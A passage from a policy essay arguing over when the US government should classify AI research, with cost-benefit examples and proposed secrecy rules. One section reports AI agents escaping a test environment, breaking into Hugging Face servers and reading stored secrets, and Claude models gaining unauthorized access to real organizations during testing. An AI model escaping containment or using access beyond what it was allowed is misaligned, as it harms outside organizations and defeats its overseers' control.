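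The public can act on a warning without knowing how the attack works. The December 2 announcement about weaknesses in encryption did not describe a method, but it led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to newer encryption, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. Even this vague warning had a cost, because the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so if it keeps an attack secret, it may have reasons to delay repairs. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two examples of the risk. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the government had promoted and would have held the keys to. The NSA also secretly influenced a standard for generating keys, which the standards agency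 later withdrew. Outside researchers are an important check on an agency with such mixed interests.

Model weights also need strong protection, because no one can recall them once they are public. But a company can guard them without a classification marking.

Limits on releasing model weights may also survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than limits on research. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the weights. A security standard would target theft more directly than classification would. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility.

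The case for secrecy is weaker for methods that raise a model's general ability, because they can have harmless as well as dangerous uses. Officials would struggle to define narrowly what to classify, and rivals may find the method or a substitute within months. A long classification period would then mainly restrict Americans. The case is stronger for methods that help produce a specific weapon, because officials can define them by the weapon.

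The case for secrecy is usually weakest for safety research and test results. A finding that a model hides its mistakes, or that a common test misses them, helps every developer who reads it. Some details should stay private, such as test questions that developers could train on or instructions for defeating a safeguard that companies still use. An evaluator can usually remove those details and publish the rest.

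### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. The company disclosed the breach on July 21. Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

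The check found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, described them and urged other laboratories to look for similar cases. Meta also reported an incident in the following weeks. OpenAI's disclosure had apparently led at least one competitor to find a problem in its own records.

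A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's later, larger search covered four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Any other company that used outside test builders could learn from this to check whether its own test environments were connected to the internet.

OpenAI's fuller report, published in August, also let outsiders judge how serious the breach was. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Disclosing that delay embarrassed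 the company, but it helps outsiders decide how far to trust OpenAI's monitoring.

A classified warning could have alerted cleared staff at Anthropic and Meta without publication, but the sender would have had to guess which companies had the same weakness. Universities, small developers and test builders without clearances would probably have missed the warning, and the public could not have asked why OpenAI was so slow to notice the problem.

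Publication had limits too. OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the breach, but limited their 91-page study to the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI would also have found this incident harder to keep quiet than one inside its own network, because the agents had attacked another organization.

### Larger harms and existing secrets

Supporters of classification can reply that a powerful AI could do more damage, and do it faster, than most technologies in the historical studies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP examined the warning and found the evidence on speed and danger uncertain, but it took seriously the possibility that jumps as large as the one from Claude Mythos could come every week or day, leaving defenders too little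 time.

Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, which could be too late for AI. They see nuclear secrecy as a useful precedent and suggest that it may have helped limit the spread and use of nuclear weapons. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can control as they do nuclear material. But an attack that AI has already found may take far fewer resources, as with the Firefox attack, which cost about $1,000.

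A larger danger strengthens the case for secrecy, but it doesn't always justify a longer marking. Suppose B is 100 times C and a rival still needs six months. A ten-year marking brings a net gain of 480C, and a one-year marking brings 588C. Both are worthwhile, but the one-year marking is better because the last nine years of the ten-year marking bring only costs.

The result reverses if secrecy remains useful after the first rival succeeds. If the benefit falls only to 10C a month, each extra month still gains a net 9C, and the ten-year marking is better. This might be true of a recipe for a biological weapon, since keeping it from one more group could save many lives, but it probably isn't true of a better training method.

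Another strong reply is that the companies already keep much of this work secret. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 but released it four months later, and companies routinely use new models internally before outsiders hear of them. The patent studies compared secret inventions with public ones, so their estimates would overstate the harm of classifying research that a company would have kept secret anyway.

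Company secrecy also reduces what classification can add. Suppose a company's own precautions would delay a rival for five months and classification would delay it for six. Suppose also that classification adds only a fifth of C to the monthly cost, because the company was already keeping the result from outsiders. Over ten years, classification then adds 24C in costs and one month of B in benefits, so it is worthwhile only if B exceeds 24C, a slightly higher threshold than in the original example.

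If the company's security is so poor that a rival would steal the result after one month, classification adds five months of delay, and B only has to exceed 4.8C. But better security at the company might gain most of those months without classification. Company secrecy is also easier to reverse, because an executive can share a method with a partner or publish it next week, while a researcher who did the same with a classified method could go to prison.

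Classification might also help the government learn what companies hide. The America First Policy Institute points out that officials know little about models that companies use only internally. They had no view at all into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which had never released a model. It proposes three remedies, any of which would close much of this gap:

- Officials could extend the voluntary testing framework to undisclosed models.
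- The president could require leading companies to give agencies access to them.
- Companies could send agencies regular reports on their best models.

None of these requires the government to classify a company's research. The government can require a company to tell officials something without banning it from telling anyone else, and agencies can receive trade secrets in confidence. RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Act gives regulators published powers to request documents and evaluate models. Companies may share more if they trust the government to protect what they hand over, which is a reason to secure the government's copy but not to restrict the company's original.

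### Rules the evidence favors

A secrecy rule for AI should specify in writing the dangerous finding it covers and exclude the rest of the field. For example, it could cover a working attack on an encryption method that people still use, but not general theory, defensive work or the fact that a weakness exists. Vague classification guides leave doubtful cases to individual officials, who have good reason to choose secrecy. Making AI methods "born secret" would be worse, because they would be classified from the moment they were created, without any official first having to identify the harm.

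The marking on an AI finding should expire within a year, or sooner if a rival publishes the finding. A one-year limit achieves little if the agency can renew the marking freely, as it can with invention secrecy orders, so a different body should approve each renewal. The agency should have to show that the finding is still dangerous and that no likely adversary already has it.

Companies and researchers need to be able to appeal to someone outside the agency that imposed the secrecy, and to get a decision within weeks. The appeals panel ISCAP often overrules agencies, which suggests that outside review is useful, but the panel has a large backlog. If rivals catch up in six months, an appeal that takes two years comes too late to help. Lifting the secrecy automatically when the panel misses its deadline would give the government a reason to staff the panel properly, though some information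 would occasionally be released too soon.

The government should publish how many AI findings it classifies each year, how many it renews the classification of, and how many it releases, sorted by broad subject. It should count findings, because a count of documents would mostly measure how many transcripts and emails AI agents produce. The yearly figures on invention secrecy showed the recent jump in new secrecy orders without disclosing any invention.

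Clearances for outside safety researchers would help with the few findings that must stay secret, but they are a poor substitute for publishing safety research that isn't dangerous. RUSI argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Cleared evaluators could check whether the government's classified test measures what officials think it does, and they could testify in appeals. But they couldn't publish the results, many foreign experts would not qualify for clearances, and the government could favor evaluators who rarely object.

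These rules should also cover informal requests. When the NSA reportedly asked companies to pause cryptography research in 2026, it published no scope, end date or means of appeal. If agencies had to put such requests in writing, let them lapse after a fixed time and include them in the yearly count, they would have less reason to avoid the formal process.
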